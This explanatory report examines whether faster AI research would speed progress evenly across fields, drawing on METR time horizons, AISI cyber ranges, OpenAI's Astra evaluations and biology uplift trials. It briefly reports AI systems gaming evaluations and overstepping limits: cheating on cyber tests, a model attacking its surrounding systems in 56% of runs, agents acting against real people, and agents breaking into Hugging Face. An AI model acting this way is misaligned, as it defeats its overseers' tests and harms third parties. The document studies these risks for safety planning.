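The result is old by AI standards. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to Mixtral 8x22B, which is a few hundred times larger. Across that range, the models would rank in much the same order on almost any test of knowledge. The computing power used in training predicted the WMDP scores about as well as the capability score did, with correlations of −0.91, −0.83 and −0.86.

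A model also needs more than hazardous knowledge to be able to help someone do harm. *FUSE* (2026) measures a model's knowledge, its resistance to misuse and the harmfulness of its answers separately, because a model with dangerous knowledge may still refuse to share it. Ren and colleagues had already found that resistance can fall as knowledge rises. On three tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), the correlation between capability and resistance was between −0.28 and −0.43. These correlations are weak, but they give no reason to expect safeguards to improve automatically as models become more capable.

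Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cyber, the last with 34 additional cyber benchmarks. The indices rise at the same overall pace because each is scaled to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against treating this shared pace as proof of even progress. If models had improved enormously at maths between those two releases and only slightly at cyber, both indices would still show a gain of 20 points.

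Anthropic has its own version of the index, covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes by an outside author. A company that used a single index to decide whether AI progress had doubled in speed would learn how fast models were improving on average, but not which dangerous abilities were improving fastest.

### How fast each field has improved

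Comparing growth rates directly across fields requires a unit that means the same thing in each. METR uses human working time to measure AI systems' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete. Its earlier work found that time horizons on software and research tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, examined whether other kinds of work show a similar trend.

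METR ran no new experiments. It took nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and for which many leading models had public scores. They included science questions, competition maths, programming and ordinary computer use. The chance that a model completes a task is roughly

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(*β* log₂(*t*/*h*)))

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, *β* is how strongly success depends on length, and *c* is the chance of guessing the answer on a multiple-choice test. For a model with a one-hour horizon, a *β* of 0.6 and no chance of guessing, the formula gives about 65% on half-hour tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 35% on two-hour tasks.

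Where METR had scores for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups, it estimated *h* and *β* together. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed *β* was 0.6, the average for its own software tasks, and worked out which horizon would produce that score. When METR tested this shortcut on its own software tasks, the estimates were usually within 25% of the original method's and always within a factor of two.

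Measuring AI capabilities by task length makes sense only if longer tasks are harder. METR left video understanding out of its main results because models did almost as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones. Some laboratory work might raise a similar problem, since a week spent waiting for cells to grow makes a procedure longer without making it much harder.

METR had to calculate the horizon differently for Tesla's driver-assistance software. It used drivers' reports collected by a website to find the average distance cars travelled before a driver had to take over, then converted that distance into minutes. If failures happen at a constant rate, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 times the average time between them, so a car that needs help every 100 minutes on average has a horizon of about 69 minutes.

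Horizons for science questions, competition maths and software were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use, such as clicking through websites and desktop programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving horizon doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

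Among digital tasks, then, time horizons differed much more in length than in growth rate. A horizon that is 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that is a lag of almost two years, which is also METR's estimate for computer use. If research in both fields went three times as fast, the lag would shrink to about eight months. An equal multiplier like this would be a reasonable model for two dangers that are both digital.

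But the rates described as "similar" still differ widely. A horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, while one that doubles every six months grows fourfold. If two fields started with equal horizons, one would have a horizon 16 times as long as the other's after a year, although part of the difference METR measured is probably noise.

The evidence for slower progress on physical tasks is thin because it comes from a single Tesla product. Tesla is also a different company with a different kind of AI system, and METR thinks Tesla's competitor Waymo is probably far ahead. The 20-month figure may therefore reflect Tesla's choices as much as the difficulty of physical tasks.

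METR has several doubts about the study. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, so the researchers estimated them. For one maths benchmark, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 problems and solved 24. METR's only evidence on fields with short horizons came from computer use, where one set of researchers traced over 75% of a sample of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. If clicking improved, horizons might rise sharply for reasons unrelated to general ability.

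The choice of benchmarks probably matters most. Researchers nearly always build benchmarks from tasks that are cheap to run and score, and developers can easily train models on the same kinds of task. Researchers may also publish a benchmark just when models are about to improve at it. Both habits would leave out fields where AI improves slowly. METR listed tests of dangerous capabilities, including one on laboratory protocols, as possible future experiments, so the study does not directly measure a biological threshold.

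Later results haven't closed this gap. In January 2026, a researcher at METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes, but one measurement cannot show a growth rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks its software results, repeats that other fields show similar exponential trends at different levels, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The tracked tasks include software, machine learning and cybersecurity, but not biology.

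Ho (2025) argued in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that software horizons may tell us little about other work. For example, the same method would have given chess computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Kwa broadly agreed, but replied that he expected more economically realistic tasks to be harder by a constant factor and to "improve at similar rates". Another commenter expected them to improve more slowly. METR's data isn't enough to tell which prediction is right, because almost all of it comes from benchmarks.

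### What makes the scores rise together

A high correlation between two fields is compatible with very different rates of progress. Take four invented models released a year apart, with horizons that double every 4 months in one field and every 20 months in another:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast field, horizon in minutes | 10 | 80 | 640 | 5,120 |
| Slow field, horizon in minutes | 10 | 15 | 23 | 35 |

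The four models rank in the same order in both fields, so the rank correlation is 1. By the fourth model, though, the horizon is nearly 150 times as long in the fast field as in the other. Epoch AI makes the related point about its own correlations that models released many years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark.

The cause of the improvement also matters. Children's height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, but better teaching would improve only their vocabulary. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in studies of AI models largely reflects model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so a study that mixes small and large models will appear to show one general ability.

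Automated research would improve AI mainly through better algorithms, and there is less reason to expect these to help every field equally than there is with larger models. More efficient training on ordinary text might help in every field, as increasing model size does, but better training on coding problems might help mainly with code. Correlations between published benchmark scores mix the effects of size, general improvements and targeted training, so they are a poor guide to the effect of any one alone.

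Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would rise together in both worlds. Automated AI research would bring the thresholds closer at equal rates only in the deep world, or in the contingent world if developers happened to divide their extra effort evenly.

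The strongest hint of a contingent world in Epoch AI's data is a second, much smaller component, which Epoch calls "Claudiness". Models that rank high on it are good at agentic tasks (those that require a series of actions) but relatively weak at vision and maths. The top five were all Claude models, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents, but the component was only borderline significant.

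Such differences between companies can be small. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the gap between maths and the general index had shrunk to 1 point or less for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 1 point is about a fifth of a doubling, or less than a month of progress if horizons double every four months. But this comparison covers only fields that developers are competing to improve, so it wouldn't reveal a field that all of them neglected.

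Training experiments test the deep view more directly, by improving a model at one skill and then measuring it on others. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks using only reinforcement learning. The model improved by between 4.7 and 20 percentage points on all six outside benchmarks, one of which consisted of projects lasting several hours, far longer than anything in its training. The paper concludes that the model had mostly learned to carry work through to the end, since it already had most of the knowledge it needed. That skill is fairly general and would be useful to an attacker in any field, although these tests give no evidence about biology.

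*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that gains transfer unequally between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended tasks. Small models improved at maths and code almost regardless of whether they trained on maths problems or ordinary chat, which implies that open-ended ability depended more on the kind of training. If larger models behave the same way, nearly any advance would improve coding and maths, while fewer would improve performance in fields that need judgement about open-ended problems.

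AI progress has also sped up once already, which provides a rough test of whether an acceleration spreads evenly across fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends before and after reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in 2024. Progress sped up on the general index, METR's horizons and a maths index, and was roughly two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among other models. An index based on WeirdML showed no acceleration.

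WeirdML also consists of computer work. A model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on this setup, whereas they had explicitly targeted programming and maths, where a program can check the answers. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before the change, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected. Still, this is the nearest thing to a direct observation of uneven acceleration. It was caused by better training methods, which automated researchers would also be trying to produce.

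Automation would give a company the equivalent of many more researchers, but managers would still decide what they worked on, so developers' choices would matter a great deal. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that most openly published work on training agents uses a single field, typically code or maths. Companies have reason to keep investing in coding because customers value it and it speeds up AI research, and cyber ability would probably improve as a side effect. Companies that wanted to sell models to drug developers might also invest heavily in biology, or they might leave certain dangerous material out of training.

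A specialised model could also bring a danger threshold closer while barely affecting the general trend. A model trained only on biological data could be very good at designing molecules and very poor at everything else, and Epoch AI acknowledges that such a model may get a low score on its index.

### Planning as if every field would speed up equally

A planner who accepts all of this might still assume that every field will speed up as much as the fastest one. Nobody has measured how much progress toward each threshold would speed up if AI research were faster, and guessing that biology will move slowly could be a disastrous mistake. Assuming equal acceleration keeps safeguards from being late because of such a guess. If biology turns out to be slower, the company will have its safeguards early, which costs some money but hurts nobody.

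This is a good argument when preparation is cheap or the company can afford to prepare for everything. It is particularly good for biology, if Google is right that defences against some biological threats are especially hard to build. A company that accepts it also can't use optimistic assumptions about one field as an excuse to delay.

The difficulty comes when staff and time are limited. At fivefold acceleration, AI reaches the invented thresholds with accelerated shares of 0.95 and 0.4 in 5.8 and 16.3 months, respectively. Suppose a company has 12 people to build safeguards, and each threshold's safeguards take 60 person-months.

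A manager who expects both thresholds on the same date has no reason to put either first. If she divides the staff equally, both sets of safeguards will be ready after 10 months, more than 4 months too late for the fast threshold. If all 12 people work on the fast threshold first, they will finish in 5 months and complete the other set by month 10, in time for both. So assuming that the thresholds will arrive together can leave the company exposed to a danger it had enough people to prepare for.

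If the manager guessed the order wrongly and had everyone work on the slow threshold first, the safeguards for the fast one would again be ready only in month 10. Unequal estimates therefore help her only if she has some evidence for them, and she should be willing to reassign people when the evidence changes.

Assuming that AI capabilities in all fields advance at the same rate is most defensible as a worst case for setting deadlines, where a company plans as if every field will move as fast as the fastest plausible one. The assumption is much weaker as a rule for dividing a fixed budget. In that case, even quite uncertain evidence about which field will reach its danger threshold first can be worth acting on, provided that the company keeps testing the field it expects to be slow.

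## How closely does cyber capability follow AI research?

Cyber seems the field most likely to speed up with faster AI research, since both consist largely of writing and testing code. A model that gets better at spotting mistakes in a training script will probably also get better at spotting mistakes in other software. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber, after its tests showed large gains in both coding and cybersecurity.

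Cyberattacks are also unusually easy to practice. A developer can copy a simulated network as many times as its servers allow, let a model attack every copy at once, and then restore them all. Unlike biology experiments, this doesn't require ordering materials or waiting for anything to grow. A program can quickly check whether an attack worked, for example by testing whether the model has retrieved a password hidden inside the network. This automatic verification lets developers use the practice attempts directly for training.

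### How a model learns from automatic checks

OpenAI's reasoning models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes through reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In a common version of this method, one round of training works like this:

1. The model makes several separate attempts at the same task, say eight.
2. A program gives each attempt a score of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
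3. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the model's weights so that the choices it made in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure one of −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that the model can solve only some of the time. Cybersecurity has many such tasks, because security professionals have built practice exercises for decades and publish long lists of known flaws in real software.

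How quickly a model can improve at a task through repeated attempts depends heavily on how long each attempt takes to score. In three weeks, a single test environment can produce about 3,000 scores for a task that a program scores in 10 minutes, but only one for a task that takes three weeks to score, such as an experiment on growing cells. Adding environments would produce more scores for the slow task, but it wouldn't shorten the wait between rounds, because the improved model can't begin a new round until the old scores are in. Not counting the time needed to adjust the model, a hundred rounds would take about 17 hours for the fast task and almost six years for the slow one.

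Long tasks are harder for models to learn from, even on a computer. If a model takes thousands of actions over a day and then receives a single 0 or 1, it is hard to tell from the score which actions helped. Developers can reduce this problem by dividing a long attack into stages and having a program score each stage.

Automated AI research could help with nearly all of this. AI systems can write new tasks, build simulated networks, program the checks and look for training methods that help models learn more from each attempt. The accelerated share *s* should therefore be close to 1 for cyber tasks that fit inside a simulation.

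Automatic checks also have a weakness, because a model may pass them without doing the task. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which models faced very hard tasks and could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Cheating can make scores misleading, but less so in cyber than elsewhere, because a model that breaks into the system holding the answers has shown some skill at breaking into systems.

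### How quickly cyber skills have improved

AISI measures cyber time horizons much as METR does for software. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

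In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

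The estimates are based on only a few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a February figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A bigger problem is that the tasks have become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can no longer use this set to measure the best models' horizons accurately.

It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The limit makes old and new models easier to compare, and without it the newest ones succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But recent models benefit most from more tokens, so the limit probably makes progress look slower than it has been.

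Two comparisons suggest that cyber ability has kept pace with general coding ability. AISI calculated from METR's results that software horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ran a study with ten professional security experts and found that cyber horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The recent pace is about 1.7 times the long-run pace, and software horizons sped up by about the same factor, from doubling about every seven months to every 4.2.

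This pattern is consistent with tight coupling but doesn't prove it. METR's software tasks include some cybersecurity tasks, so the series partly measure the same thing, and the studies cover slightly different periods and success rates. The speedup also followed the arrival of reasoning models, not the automation of AI research. Still, a general improvement in training methods seems to have sped up progress in both fields by a similar factor.

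### From single tasks to whole networks

A real attack requires many successful steps in a row. According to AISI, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on isolated expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. To test longer attacks, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack safely. Its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, around 20 machines. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

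AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint (a newer saved version) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

Each checkpoint had only ten attempts, so the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be luck. But the later checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that capability can jump noticeably between versions of one model. A company that tests only its final releases could miss such a jump.

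Completion rates can also exaggerate how suddenly a model has improved. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model gets one try at each, and success at one step doesn't affect the next. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will finish only about 3% of attempts (0.9^32 ≈ 0.03). At 99% per step, it will finish about 72%. A fairly modest improvement in reliability can therefore turn a model that almost never finishes into one that usually does, even if AI research has not sped up.

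AISI spent five months building the next range, "Zero Energy", which was much harder. It simulates a research company's network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

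In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved the Zero Energy cyber range. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median time fell from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

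The way the models worked is also evidence of a link with AI research. Much like AI researchers, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The skills that carry over between the two fields probably include investigating unfamiliar problems as well as writing code.

Zero Energy was still easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which most companies rely on.

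Other choices probably made the results too low. AISI did not give the models a human partner, and it expects that larger budgets or better supporting software could improve their performance. It described the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh of the NCSC thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He did not think the test showed that they could evade a capable security team.

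### Why OpenAI rated Astra as Critical

OpenAI had reached its own judgement about Astra months earlier, partly by testing it on real software. It based its August warning on a few days of internal evaluations and expert opinion.

By September, Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers during training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. During the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, Astra found new flaws in a browser and an operating system that had both been hardened against attack, and turned those flaws into working attacks. OpenAI decided, based on this evidence, that Astra met the threshold.

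To reach Critical, a model must do this in "many" hardened critical systems or carry out entire novel attacks on its own. One browser and one operating system are impressive examples but not obviously "many", so the company's conclusion depends partly on a judgement about how far these successes would extend to other systems.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, provides some outside evidence. Its FrontierCyber benchmark uses current software and hardware, with no planted flaws and with goals whose completion the testers can verify. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports results on simulated operations and on smaller, well-defined tasks:

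| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Operations with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Small tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Small tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Small tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding, but both could be right if Irregular's hardest targets were better protected than OpenAI's, or if the companies use "hardened" differently. It is safer to treat Astra as near the boundary of the Critical level than as far beyond it.

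Astra hardly improved on GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion, the skill an intruder would need most against an alert defender, though it improved on nearly everything else that Sol hadn't already mastered. Irregular had only 22 small tasks in all, so the evasion score comes from very few examples. If larger tests confirm it, skills would advance at different rates even within cyber.

### What would slow the capability

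Human defenders may explain some of this. Zero Energy had automatic protection software but no security team, so a model's conspicuous activity might have had no consequences. Developers also can't easily train models against real security teams. People are expensive, respond at human speed and can't be copied, so practice against them would produce scores slowly.

Suppose models are 10 months away from reliably beating a good security team, and one of those months consists of exercises against people. If AI research becomes three times as fast, the wait will fall to 4 months, compared with about 3.3 months if all the work could speed up. The difference is small, and it could disappear if developers trained their models against AI defenders instead of people. AISI is already adding active defences to its ranges.

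Industrial equipment could be a larger obstacle. Power stations and factories use specialised machines, some of them decades old, and a developer can't cheaply obtain thousands of copies to practise on or risk breaking them. A simulation can replace some of this practice, but a real machine may behave differently. Progress on attacks that need a precise physical effect should therefore speed up less than progress on attacks against office networks. This obstacle did not prevent OpenAI from finding that Astra met its Critical threshold, because browsers and operating systems are much easier to obtain than industrial machines.

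The age of industrial systems also makes them vulnerable. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* describes energy systems that were never meant to connect to the internet, and older equipment that owners may be unable to update. A shortage of machines to practise on might delay an attacker, but weak defences could offset that delay.

Restrictions on testing real targets probably delay cyber capability less than one might expect. A developer can't lawfully let a model practise on another company's network without permission, but it can obtain much of the software that the company uses and test its own copy, as Irregular did. It can't easily reproduce the forgotten computers and odd settings of a real organisation's network.

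AISI has tightened its rules since some of its agents took action against real people during a test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, by October, had added live monitoring and stricter limits on internet access. Pausing outside testing doesn't slow the models' progress, but governments learn about it later.

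Cyber capability grows more slowly when a developer pauses training. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it kept larger reinforcement learning runs on hold until August 28. It used the time to isolate its training systems and improve monitoring. Such a pause slows progress in every field, as a chip shortage does.

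### What would mainly reduce the harm

Safeguards make a released model's abilities harder to misuse but don't remove those abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for harmful cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's results with the safeguards turned off show what someone could do with a stolen copy, or with an equally capable model without safeguards.

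That protection may last only months. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months is about one to one and a half doublings. Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Faster AI research would probably shorten the lag if every developer benefited, but might lengthen it if only the leading companies did.

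Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. OpenAI plans to give defenders wider access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Repairs mostly reduce harm, but they can also delay a model from reaching a threshold that depends on how secure real systems are. If defenders make those systems harder to break into, a model may have to improve just to stay as close to OpenAI's Critical level as it was.

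Security experts disagree about how worrying the remaining risk is. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some think established security measures can largely control it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh also thinks the necessary tools already exist, but he wants organisations to use them much more urgently. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may come from people getting better at recognising AI's involvement, but the figures give little support to the idea that existing defences are keeping up.

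Finding a flaw and writing a patch are software work, so AI could speed them up as much as it speeds up attacks. Installing the patch is often slower, because an organisation has to find every affected machine, check that the change won't break anything and sometimes shut down a service. Suppose an attacker needs 30 days to turn a flaw into a working attack, and a defender also needs 30 days, 5 to find the flaw and write a patch and 25 to install it everywhere. If AI makes all the software work five times as fast, the attacker will finish in 6 days and the defender in 26. Following the NCSC's advice to fix flaws within hours would close this gap, but owners of equipment that can't be updated can only isolate it, replace it or take it offline.

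## How much biological capability can grow without a laboratory?

Biologists do a lot of their work at a computer, or in silico. They read papers, plan experiments, work out why earlier ones failed and design molecules. The rest requires people or robots in a wet lab. Faster AI research could bring some biological thresholds much closer even if it improved only the in silico work, because those thresholds concern how much a model helps people, and companies test that help mostly with questions and written plans.

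Faster AI research wouldn't improve all this computer work equally. Almost any better model learns more from the existing scientific literature. Advice on a failed experiment comes partly from that literature and partly from experience that nobody wrote down. Planning needs judgement about which ideas are worth trying, and a program can't easily score that judgement. Design often relies on laboratory measurements, even when the designer never works in a laboratory.

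### Knowledge and troubleshooting

The Virology Capabilities Test, designed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of questions about practical problems that come up in virology laboratories. Each question contains several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the correct ones, so low scores are normal even for specialists. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000.

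When the test came out in 2025, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). Anthropic reports that Claude models went from below the expert score to well above it within a year. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that April 2026 model's score as 57.4%.

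Most other tests of this kind are now too easy to show whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models mostly scored below experts on public multiple-choice tests in early 2023, then rapidly approached perfect scores. One would expect this rise if *s* were close to 1 for biological knowledge, but the scores don't show why the models improved.

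### What novices gain

A model that knows more than an expert helps a novice only if the novice can get that knowledge out of it. Early studies found little sign that people could. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement over using the internet alone, and that improvement could have been due to chance. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model.

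Models from mid-2025 had a larger effect. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding task, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with AI could compare answers from several leading models.

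Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the percentage of right answers. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The gain varied a lot between tests:

| Test | Mean score, internet only | Mean score, with AI models |
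|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| A coding task from ABC-Bench | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 |

Novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts scored 0.222 on the Virology Capabilities Test and 0.310 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and they scored higher than the novices only in molecular biology.

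AI made no clear difference to performance on the Long-Form Virology task. Everyone had received the most important scientific paper, so they had to interpret it rather than find it. Much of AI's benefit on other tasks may therefore have come from finding the right information quickly. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result alone can't establish that explanation.

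Novices assisted by models usually scored lower than the models did alone. In molecular biology, the models alone scored 0.492 and the assisted novices 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the models scored 0.605 and the assisted novices 0.422. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, the assisted novices scored 0.278 and the best model 0.211. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, but those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher.

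So a trial of this kind can underestimate how much a model can help. If users learn to hand over whole tasks, their results could improve sharply even if the model's knowledge of biology stays the same. But they can hand over a whole task only when the result is an answer or a file, so a novice who lets a model fill in a test for her would still have to do the pipetting herself.

Ten people answered all the written questions, so their individual habits could have affected the results. They also knew whether they had AI, which may have changed how hard they tried. Even with AI, they were right only about 45% of the time when they reported being completely certain. A confident mistake that loses a point on a test could waste weeks in a laboratory.

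### Trials with trained biologists

Tests on novices are not much use for judging CB-2, which concerns trained and well-funded teams. In April 2026, Anthropic reported several trials of Claude Mythos Preview with trained biologists. The trials used an earlier version of the model with literature search tools and without the usual safeguards.

In one trial, more than a dozen specialists questioned the model about the whole course of a weapons project and rated its help from 0 to 4. A score of 2 meant specific information that would save an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading specialist. The median was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability, but considers CB-2 plausible only if at least a third of the experts give a 4.

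The specialists praised the model's ability to bring together published research from different fields, but found it overconfident, prone to making experiments more complicated than necessary, and poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. In a separate trial, people with biology PhDs used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios. Every plan had critical shortcomings, as did those the model produced on its own. Experts, by contrast, could consistently construct scenarios that were largely feasible.

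Anthropic also asked biologists to write a detailed laboratory protocol for a virus already described in print. According to *Section 2*, participants who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, while those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. *Claude Mythos Preview*, another outside summary, reports that participants with only the internet averaged 11.6 mistakes. It gives 6.5 rather than 6.6 for Opus 4.6, so the figures are best treated as approximate.

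Reducing the average number of critical mistakes in a protocol may not matter much until the average is very low. If mistakes occur independently, the chance that a protocol has none is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number. An average of 4.3 would leave about 1.4% of protocols without a critical mistake, while an average of 1 would leave about 37%. Steady progress could therefore look harmless for a long time and then suddenly produce a real ability, as it can with long cyberattacks. But this calculation covers only mistakes in the written protocol, and a biologist with a perfect protocol can still fail in the laboratory.

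Mythos Preview did much better at a computational task in which it used a small amount of experimental data to predict how well biological sequences would work and to design better ones. It was the first model to nearly match leading experts at this task. A program can score the task, whereas people have to score the quality of a research plan. The difference in performance fits the pattern in cyber, where models improved quickly at tasks that can be checked automatically, though one model's results are weak evidence for that pattern.

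Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, also fell short of CB-2. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examined the public evidence and pointed out how much the conclusion depended on evaluations run by people. Relying on people would also slow training, because developers can't ask a panel of virologists to rate a hundred thousand research plans. That leaves developers fewer ways to improve scientific judgement directly, though it might still improve as a side effect of better general reasoning.

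### Coding agents and biological design tools

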